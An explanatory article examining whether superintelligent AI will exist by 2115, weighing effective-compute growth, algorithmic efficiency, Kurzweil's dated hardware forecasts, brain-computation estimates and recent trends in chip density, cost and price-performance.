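# Will a superintelligent AI exist by 2115? The argument that software progress can make up for slower hardware

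## What is being claimed, and how does the argument run?

The claim is that somebody will have built a superintelligent AI by 2115, which is 89 years from December 2026. Nobody has built one so far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means an AI that performs about as well as humans across most intellectual tasks.

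For decades, one reason to expect more capable machines was that computers kept getting cheaper and faster. But chips can't shrink forever, so one objection to any confident forecast is that hardware progress will slow and AI progress will slow with it. The usual reply is that researchers keep improving software to get more out of the same machine, and those gains might make up for the hardware slowdown. Much of the case for superintelligence by 2115 depends on whether that reply is right.

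### What would settle the matter

The words "greatly" and "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition are open to some interpretation. In a 1998 essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he had required the machine to be much smarter than the most capable people in nearly every field, and he counted wisdom, social skills and creativity in science among those fields. He also excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they aren't intellects and they do much worse than a human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

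*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter standard, and one that somebody could at least imagine testing. Its superintelligence would reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The fixed year matters because better tools make people more capable. Without it, humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. The report also counts millions of copies of one model, working in parallel, as a single superintelligence. Bostrom's essay likewise allowed a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers.

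The claim would be true on Bostrom's definition if a system in 2115 far outperformed the best specialists in medicine, mathematics, engineering, negotiation and nearly everything else. If the system also outperformed whole research fields, it would meet DeepMind's definition. A collection of narrow systems would meet neither definition. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, but each is useless outside its domain. An AI at ordinary human level would also fall short. Because the claim is that superintelligence *will exist*, it would also be false if people knew how to build one but chose not to, even if everything its proponents said about computers were right.

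### How to count computation

AI researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. A model's training compute is the total number of operations its developers use to train it, that is, to adjust it to a large body of data until it performs well. For the most compute-intensive models, this total has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks.

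Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is easy to confuse with price-performance, which is the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, measured in FLOP per dollar. The two can change independently, since a manufacturer can add transistors without lowering the price per operation, or cut prices without adding transistors. Budget is the main limit on AI developers, so price-performance is the more relevant measure.

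The corresponding measure for software is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute it takes than before to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares the number of operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2018, the best design needed one twenty-fifth as many operations as AlexNet.

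They then put hardware and software into one number, effective compute. Suppose that nobody had had a clever idea since 2012 and that developers could only scale up the old models, with more operations and more data. How much compute would they have needed to match the models of 2018? The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in raw operations, and each operation now did the work of 25, so effective compute had grown 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million times. Hernandez and Brown called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, though they suspected that 25 was too low. In general:

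effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a more careful version, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Price-performance f_h converts an investment i into operations, and algorithmic efficiency f_a converts those operations into performance p. In this formula, f_a doesn't have to be a plain multiplier. A new algorithm might help a huge training run far more than a small one, a possibility that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises and leaves for later work. If so, simple multiplication gives the wrong answer whenever hardware stops growing.

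*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a figure for effective compute also depends on the chosen measure of performance, and is only as informative as that measure. An algorithm that cuts the compute needed to recognise pictures by a factor of 25 may not reduce the compute needed to prove theorems.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument for 2115 runs as follows.

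1. AI systems have become more capable as effective compute has grown.
2. Effective compute is the product of price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency.
3. Price-performance may grow more slowly in future than it has until now.
4. Algorithmic efficiency will keep growing all the same.
5. So effective compute will reach whatever level superintelligence requires before 2115.
6. Enough effective compute yields superintelligence.

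There is good evidence that AI capability has been linked to compute in the past. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the performance of frontier language models to the compute behind them, and finds that the share due to scaling has risen from 77% to 88%. This is a slight problem for the argument, because the study measures physical compute. If physical compute accounts for most of the performance at the frontier, then software has not yet been shown to be able to advance the frontier alone.

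The slowdown in hardware is a concession, since the conclusion would be easier to reach if price-performance kept improving at the same pace. The argument depends on the premise that software will keep improving even if hardware slows, and the evidence for this is contested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains to two innovations that help more as models get bigger, which suggests that some of what looks like software progress was due to growing hardware.

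Still, the most disputed step is the last one, from enough effective compute to superintelligence. The wrong program can waste any amount of compute. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every serious domain, including chess, however much compute it gets. They also leave open how capability will respond to more effective compute. It might grow in proportion, or each further small improvement might require a tenfold increase, in which case progress would be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), disputes a more dramatic version of the step, in which self-improving AIs quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. But Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence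 even if none of them were a genius. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that AGI has already been achieved.

### Two things "compensate" can mean

The claim that software will compensate for slower hardware may mean only that progress will continue at a slower rate (the weak reading), or that software progress will speed up enough to keep the total rate unchanged (the strong reading). The two are easy to confuse, but they require quite different evidence.

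Genewein and colleagues estimate that price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, grows about 1.5 times a year, investment in computing hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. If one of them stops growing, its factor becomes 1. For price-performance, this means that a dollar buys as much computation as it did the year before, and developers keep buying.

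| What still grows | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow ten-billion-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, spending and software | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times | 9.5 years |
| Spending and software | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times | 11.4 years |
| Software only | 3 times | 21 years |

The rounded rate would produce a ten-billion-fold increase in a decade. The DeepMind team estimates that for every copy of an AI that can run today, such an increase would allow more copies than there are people on Earth. Nobody knows whether it would be enough for superintelligence, so it serves here only as a common benchmark for comparing the three rates.

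Price-performance is the smallest of the three factors. It accounts for about a sixth of the growth, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply, so losing it would slow growth by only about that much. Its share may be smaller still, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about 1.3 times a year. Spending matters more, but it can't grow at 2.5 times a year for long, because ten years at that rate would multiply the bill more than nine thousand times. The last row of the table is probably the relevant one for most of the period to 2115.

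The weak reading needs only the figures in the table. The rate drops from 11.25 to 7.5 or to 3, and everything takes longer. On the strong reading, software has to restore the full rate. With price-performance flat and spending still growing, software would have to improve by a factor of 4.5 a year instead of 3, because 11.25 ÷ 2.5 = 4.5. Its doubling time would have to fall from about seven and a half months to five and a half. If spending also stopped growing, software would have to supply all 11.25 and double every three and a half months.

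Software improvements can spread faster than hardware improvements. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats a software improvement as a gain for all existing computers, while a better chip helps only those who buy new ones. But this doesn't explain why researchers would start finding software improvements faster just as hardware progress slows.

The usual answer is that AI will take over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* holds that once AI systems can fully automate that research, software alone could plausibly drive accelerating progress with hardware held constant. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled a related idea mathematically, with a fixed stock of computers and a fixed number of human researchers, and calibrated the model on recent AI progress. Progress accelerated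 without outside help in 49% of his simulations. Such self-sustaining acceleration is more than the strong reading requires, since software only has to make up for the slower hardware, but it would eventually make up for any such loss. The largest uncertainty was the current pace of efficiency progress, on which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. With inputs this uncertain, a result near 50% is reason to take the strong reading seriously but far from enough to base a forecast on.

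### Why 2115 needs only the weak reading

Which reading is right would matter a great deal for a forecast for 2030, but it matters little for one for 2115. In the table, losing both the hardware gains and the growth in spending causes a delay of about eleven and a half years, and the deadline is 89 years away. To grow ten-billion-fold in that time, effective compute has to multiply by only about 1.3 each year. Software progress alone could achieve this if it doubled effective compute every two years and eight months, less than a quarter of the pace in the DeepMind estimate.

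A distant deadline doesn't help if software progress stalls. Suppose that better software can get at most another factor of a thousand out of today's hardware. At a tripling every year, it would reach that limit in a little over six years, and the remaining eight decades would add nothing. Some limit must exist, since tripling every year until 2115 would mean a gain of about 10^42, which is not a credible extrapolation. The weak reading holds only if superintelligence becomes possible before software reaches the limit. Tadepalli's model can't settle whether it does. In the simulations where progress fails to take off, it continues at a falling rate, but the equations include no ceiling, so this continued progress is an assumption.

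Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made an argument close to the weak reading in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They saw a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue, that hardware trends determine progress in software, or that AI progress would speed up rather than slow down. They listed an end to Moore's law among several possible "speed bumps", along with a shortage of easy discoveries and the collapse of society. They also listed things that could speed progress up, including better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience and the money to be made. They thought that many different routes lead to advanced AI, so the failure of any one trend would not necessarily prevent it.

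Because the argument relies on no particular trend, it is hard to refute, but it also gives no basis for predicting how fast anything will happen. Its conclusion that there is a substantial chance of superintelligence is also much weaker than a prediction that superintelligence will exist. Its best-known example of software progress comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003 the program Deep Junior played at the same level with a hundredth of that computing speed. This is an improvement of a little over 2 times a year, well above the 1.3 times a year that the long deadline requires, but the example covers only six years and a single game.

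## When did Kurzweil expect cheap human-level hardware, and did it arrive?

Muehlhauser and Salamon tried not to depend on any single trend. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for early reading machines and speech recognition, based his dated forecasts mostly on one trend, the price-performance of computers. Some of those dates have passed, so we can compare his forecasts with the hardware that exists.

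In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer with the same power by about 2020. He expected good software models of intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that what he calls the Singularity, when technology changes so fast that people can't keep up without merging with it, would come in 2045, and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps that date.

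### The $1,000 brain

Kurzweil has given 2020, 2023 and 2025 as the year in which $1,000 would buy as much computation as a human brain performs, and accounts of his work differ on which date they give.

Kurzweil's first forecast, for 2020, appeared in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated that the brain does 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised chips could do about two billion such calculations a second. If that number doubled every year, 23 doublings would bring it close to the brain estimate by 2020. Kurzweil repeated both the date and the brain estimate in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

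The year 2023 comes from a formula. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, fitted a curve to 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the later book, gives it in a form that simplifies to:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.40^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. For 2023 the formula gives about 10^16, which is the brain estimate in the 2005 book. It reaches the older estimate of 2 × 10^16 less than a year later, so the 2001 essay could also give 2023. But in the same essay Kurzweil expected personal computers to match the brain "by around 2020", so he apparently didn't think three years mattered much.

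The third date, 2025, comes from the main chart in the 2005 book, where general-purpose processors reach 10^16 calculations a second. Kurzweil thought specialised chips, like those already used in video games, could bring this forward by about eight years. Some summaries use 2025 for a different event. In a timeline in Computerwoche, a German trade paper, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second in 2020, and computers simulate a whole human brain in 2025.

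The formula is more ambitious than an ordinary exponential, because the rate of growth also grows. It has price-performance rising about 1.8 times a year in 2001 and more than 2.1 times a year in 2023. Kurzweil's reason for this was a simple model. The speed V of a computer is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V. So dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is plain exponential growth. He then added that spending on computation also grows exponentially, which gives

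dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W

and makes the growth doubly exponential. But nothing in this model allows the next improvement to be harder to find than the last one, which is exactly what people who expect hardware to slow down are worried about.

Kurzweil dated the Singularity by extending the same trend. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations a second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. Each year's new machines would then add 10^26 calculations a second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil considered this change big enough to call the Singularity.

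AI Impacts questions why the disruption should wait for a billionfold advantage when the machines would already match humanity in the early 2030s. The 2045 date also doesn't quite fit the formula in the appendix, which implies that $1,000 won't buy 10^26 calculations a second until 2049. So 2045 is best read as a rough guess about when machines' computing power would vastly exceed humanity's.

### How to put a number on a brain

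All of these dates depend on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. One way to estimate this is from the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and how often they carry signals. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher but might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to make a signal stand out from the noise.

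The estimate of the computing power needed rises if the details inside each connection matter. For a simulation that captured them, Kurzweil assumed 1,000 calculations per signal, which gave a total of 10^19 calculations per second.

The other common method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs perform similar operations. As Moravec described it for Edge, the retina checks about a million points for edges and movement roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions a second.

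The estimate depends on how one scales up. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle compared numbers of nerve cells instead of volumes and got 10^12 to 10^14. He also suggested checking the estimate by dividing the brain's power use, roughly 25 watts, by the energy one basic operation uses, which gives an upper limit on the number of operations per second.

The retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. Bostrom suspected that it is more efficient than the cortex, because evolution has probably had more success in optimising a simple task. If so, 10^14 would be too high. But neurons in the cortex tend to have many more connections than cells in the retina, so each might do more work. Most people who have looked at this would say they know of no decisive argument either way, and later estimates still differ widely.

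*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, estimates the computing power needed to copy a particular brain. The estimate is about 10^18 FLOP/s if the copy needs only the network of neurons and their spikes, and about 10^22 if it also needs the electrical behaviour along each neuron's branches. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, estimates only the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks equally well. After consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough with the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

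The last column of this table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount if Kurzweil's formula were right.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Year on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina | 10^14 | 2017 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 2020 |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10^16 | 2023 |
| Bostrom (1998), synapse count | 10^17 | 2026 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | 2029 |
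| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10^19 | 2032 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates differ by only 15 years. Kurzweil made the same point in 2001, when he estimated that a factor of 100 would change the date by about six years. The effect on the date is this small only while price-performance grows quickly. A 100-fold improvement takes 6.6 years if price-performance doubles every year, 13 years if it doubles every two years, and nearly 18 years if it grows 1.3 times a year, the lower of the two rates in the previous section. Even 18 years is short compared with the time left until 2115.

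Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, complained that Kurzweil had based his predictions on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated them. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil put most estimates between 10^14 and 10^15 but chose 10^16 to be cautious. He has since lowered his estimate to 10^14, so his forecast now requires a hundredth as much computing power.

### Did the machine arrive?

Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,230 in 2005 dollars. Its speed depends on precision, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. Scientific simulations often need 32 or 64 bits, while neural networks usually work with 16 and sometimes with 8 or 4.

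| Precision | Peak operations per second | Per $1,000 in 2005 dollars | Shortfall against 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10^14 | 8.5 × 10^13 | 117 times |
| 16-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 29 times |
| 8-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 6.8 × 10^14 | 15 times |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 times |

So the forecast in its 2005 form failed at every precision. Nvidia advertises a figure twice as high as the last row, but that figure includes operations the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Even the table overstates how much computing power a buyer gets for the money. It uses the list price, though many buyers have paid well over that, and it leaves out the computer that a card needs around it. It also treats each Nvidia operation as one of Kurzweil's calculations, but what he counts as one calculation at a connection is usually a multiplication and an addition, which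 Nvidia counts as two operations.

With a brain estimate of 10^14, the forecast came true comfortably at 16-bit precision and very nearly came true at 32-bit. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, it came true only at 4-bit. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year from now on, the 16-bit figure will reach 10^16 between 2033 and 2038, ten to fifteen years after the date in the appendix.

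Kurzweil's own recent numbers give much the same result. He told Science Friday that a constant dollar now buys 135 billion calculations a second, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. In the same answer he cited a 75-quadrillion-fold increase since 1939, which would imply a speed about four times higher but still well below 10^16. Kurzweil also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, equivalent to a doubling about every 16 months. But the acceleration he predicted didn't happen. His formula implied a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

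Speed is also the measure on which the card looks best. Bostrom observed in 1998 that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second, and concluded that speed would be the bottleneck in simulating a brain. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or one byte for every 3,300 32-bit operations per second. A network with Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would fill more than 3,000 such cards at one byte per connection. Moving the data is harder still, because the card can read about 1.8 terabytes from its memory each second, and reading every connection 200 times a second would take about 11,000 times that. Real neurons mostly fire less often, so this overstates the problem, but probably not by enough to make human-level hardware possible for $1,000.

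Developers have never trained the leading AI models on machines at this price. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its 2023 language model. One RTX 5090 running at its full 16-bit speed would take about 1,500 years to do that much computation, if the model fitted in its memory. OpenAI used a data centre with thousands of chips, and developers have since trained models with much more computation.

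A brain that performs 10^16 operations a second would take 63 years, most of a human lifetime, to do as many operations as GPT-4's training. At 10^14 it would take 6,300 years. But equal amounts of computation don't guarantee equal abilities, since a teenager can learn to drive a car in a few dozen hours and GPT-4 couldn't.

### Where the software was supposed to come from

Bostrom's forecast is a clearer example than Kurzweil's of the gap between hardware and AI, because he was right about the hardware. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed that by October 2005. He expected 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak speed above that in 2016. He also made what he called a wild guess that the neuroscience needed for the software would take fifteen years, until about 2012,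 but nobody had human-level AI in 2012 or 2016.

Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and thought the most compelling way to get the software was to reverse-engineer the brain. In Kurzweil's view, researchers could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every connection, and by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. Kurzweil's timing again depended on exponential trends. As AI Impacts summarises the argument, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and working models followed soon after the data. In 2005 Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades.

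Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but thought that software as capable as a person would first require a scientific understanding of how human thinking works. They argued that progress in this understanding slows down rather than growing exponentially, because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories have to become. Allen and Greaves expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether the Singularity was near. If they were right, the claim that a superintelligent AI will exist by 2115 would be seriously in doubt.

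Kurzweil answered a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He pointed to large measured gains in software for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem. But he mainly argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that about half of this describes the brain. In his view, the cortex repeats a few patterns an enormous number of times, so a scientist who understands a pattern doesn't need to study each copy.

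The genome argument puts some limit on how long the brain's initial design can be. But a commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, who was inclined to accept the argument, noted that it doesn't show how hard the program would be to write or how much computing power it would need. A short program can be extremely hard to find. The argument also leaves out everything a brain gets from growing up in a body and a society.

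Allen and Greaves have been more accurate than Kurzweil about neuroscience so far. Kurzweil allowed two decades for a detailed account of how all the brain's regions work, and that period ended in 2025 without one. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and explaining how it works would take much more than a wiring diagram.

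But AI developers didn't wait for the explanation before training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and images. They used backpropagation, which adjusts each connection a little to reduce the network's errors. Bostrom had written in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and didn't scale well. A Cato Institute review of Kurzweil's latest book attributes the success of this approach to cheap computing power and plentiful training examples. Kurzweil writes in the book, as quoted by Prometheus Root, that an advantage of such networks is that they can solve problems without anyone understanding them.

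This undermines the main premise of *The Singularity Isn't Near*. The complexity brake may well apply to the study of the brain, but it delays AI only if AI depends on that study. Kurzweil was wrong about the main route to AI too, although in 2001 he also suggested that people could train massively parallel neural networks to understand language and then have them read the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. That is a fair description of how language models learned two decades later.

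Kurzweil may still be right about when a machine will pass the Turing test. He has publicly bet that one will do so by 2029. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when the model was told to adopt a human persona. Kurzweil's bet has stricter terms, with two-hour interviews. Passing even that version would show only that a machine can imitate a person in conversation, which is much less than superintelligence.

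How the software arrived is the part of this history that matters most for the argument about 2115. Developers used far more computation than $1,000 would buy to train large neural networks, a method that had looked unpromising on the small computers of 1998. Cheap hardware didn't produce AI by itself, but it's hard to see how anyone could have found out that large networks work without the hardware to train them.

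## Are hardware gains slowing?

Some hardware gains are slowing, but the one that matters most to AI developers, computation per dollar, is not. Transistor density is growing much more slowly than it used to, and transistors have stopped getting cheaper. Yet a dollar spent on AI chips still buys about one and a half times as much computation as it did the year before. Engineers have sustained this growth partly with methods that work only once, and physics limits how much conventional chips can improve.

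### Density, speed and cost

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, so its plans are a good guide to transistor density. Its A14 manufacturing process, due in 2028, will fit about 1.2 times as many transistors into the same area as its N2 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). TechPowerUp reported that N2 was due to enter volume production in 2025, so the gain is roughly 6% a year, and density would take more than eleven years to double. Other steps on the roadmap are smaller. A16, designed for data centres, improves density by 7–10% over a refined version of N2, and A13 by about 6% over A14. These figures are TSMC's claims about its own future products, so they are unlikely to be too low.

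A manufacturer can also keep up with Moore's law by using more silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its B200, from 2024, has 208 billion. That is faster growth than Moore's law requires, but the B200 is two large pieces of silicon joined together. Each piece has only 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100, and the buyer pays for both.

Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, stopped rising much earlier. Until the mid-2000s chip makers relied on Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. When they shrink every dimension of a transistor to 1/k and cut the voltage V by the same factor, its capacitance C also falls to 1/k, so the energy of one switch, proportional to CV², falls to 1/k³. The transistor can switch k times as fast, so its power falls only to 1/k². Its area also falls to 1/k², so the heat from each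 square millimetre stays the same.

This worked only while the voltage could keep falling. At low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures that put leakage at about 0.01% of a chip's switching power when features were a micrometre wide, and roughly 10% at a tenth of that width. A new shape of transistor cut the leakage in the 2010s, but the voltage is still around 0.7 volts. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004, while the H100 runs at 1.83 GHz and Nvidia's RTX 5090, from 2025, at about 2.4 GHz. The newer chips are far faster only because they do thousands of operations at once, and they run hot. The H100 gives off 700 watts from 814 square millimetres.

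Gains in energy efficiency have slowed less. Ho and colleagues cite the finding that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives both 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, but doubling every 2.7 years is a gain of only 29% a year. The actual rate is probably between the two, since the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020, a gain of 32% a year.

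The cost of a transistor used to fall by about 30% with each new manufacturing process. Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate* describes Google data in which the decline stopped at the 28-nanometre process, more than a decade ago. The 3-nanometre process brought a small gain. SemiAnalysis estimated that it fitted 56% more transistors into the same area for 35% more money, the weakest improvement in over 50 years.

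Whether N2 makes transistors cheaper depends on the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a report that N2 wafers cost 66% more than 3-nanometre ones. PhoneArena cites another that puts the increase at 10–20%. Density rises by about 15% between the two processes, so a transistor costs 44% more under the higher estimate and about the same under the lower one. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that the cost per transistor is now rising. None of these estimates shows a return to the old 30% cuts.

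Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Epoch AI's overview gives a longer-run rate of 32% a year since the early 2010s, or a doubling every 2.5 years. Growth since 2023 has been faster than that, so there is no sign of a slowdown, though one change of generation is thin evidence that progress has sped up.

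| Trend | Earlier pace | Latest pace | Slower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Doubling about every 2 years | About 6% a year, 2025–2028 (planned) | Yes, much |
| Clock speed | Rose quickly until the mid-2000s | Roughly flat | Stopped |
| Energy efficiency | Doubling every 1.5 years until 2000 | Doubling every 2 to 2.7 years | Somewhat, but steady since 2000 |
| Cost per transistor | Fell about 30% per generation | Flat or rising | Stopped |
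| AI-chip price-performance | Doubling about every 2.5 years | Doubling every 1.7 years | No |

### How AI chips kept improving

Even if transistors stop getting cheaper, price-performance can still improve if each one does more useful arithmetic. An ordinary processor uses most of its transistors to fetch instructions and decide what to do next. An AI chip shares this control circuitry among many arithmetic units, and recent ones have tensor cores, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once. According to Epoch AI, graphics chips' raw operations per second have grown by only about 20% a year, and further gains have come from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

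Specialisation can't go on for ever. From the H100's specifications, Ho and colleagues calculate that it has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They guess that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Designers could therefore gain perhaps another factor of ten by removing everything else, but the chip could then only multiply.

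Using shorter numbers is the clearest example of a gain that developers can make only once. Common number formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and according to Epoch AI's overview, there is little or no room to go further. The 49% figure excludes this gain because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in them. A developer who also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic in those years gained more than 49% a year, but little of that extra gain is left.

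Memory and packaging have more room to improve. Manufacturers stack memory chips and mount them right beside the processor, which shortens the distance data has to travel. They have also improved the links between processors. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that the H100's own links carry seven times as much data as the standard connection inside a computer. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Zhang says TSMC now makes packages 3.5 times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one go. He expects packages 5 and 9 times as large as that area, and eventually systems that fill an entire wafer.

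These changes matter most for running finished models, which often leaves processors waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP per dollar therefore understates recent progress somewhat. But a larger package also costs more because it contains more silicon and memory.

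Lower profit margins could also make computation cheaper. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's newest chip in Epoch AI's data. Much of that gap may be Nvidia's profit, because Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay. Competition could push Nvidia to accept less profit and lower its prices, but this gain would end once the profit was gone.

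### Better chips or just more of them?

Most of the growth in AI training compute has come from using more chips and training for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for 40% of the growth, longer training runs for 33% and better chips for only 27%. There is also a limit to how long runs can get. If those shares still hold and training compute grows fivefold a year, runs get 1.7 times longer each year, so a 100-day run would grow to 16 months in three years.

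The cost of training a frontier model is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The computing power of the largest data centre has grown almost as fast, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. In September 2024 the largest had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds anything bigger by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

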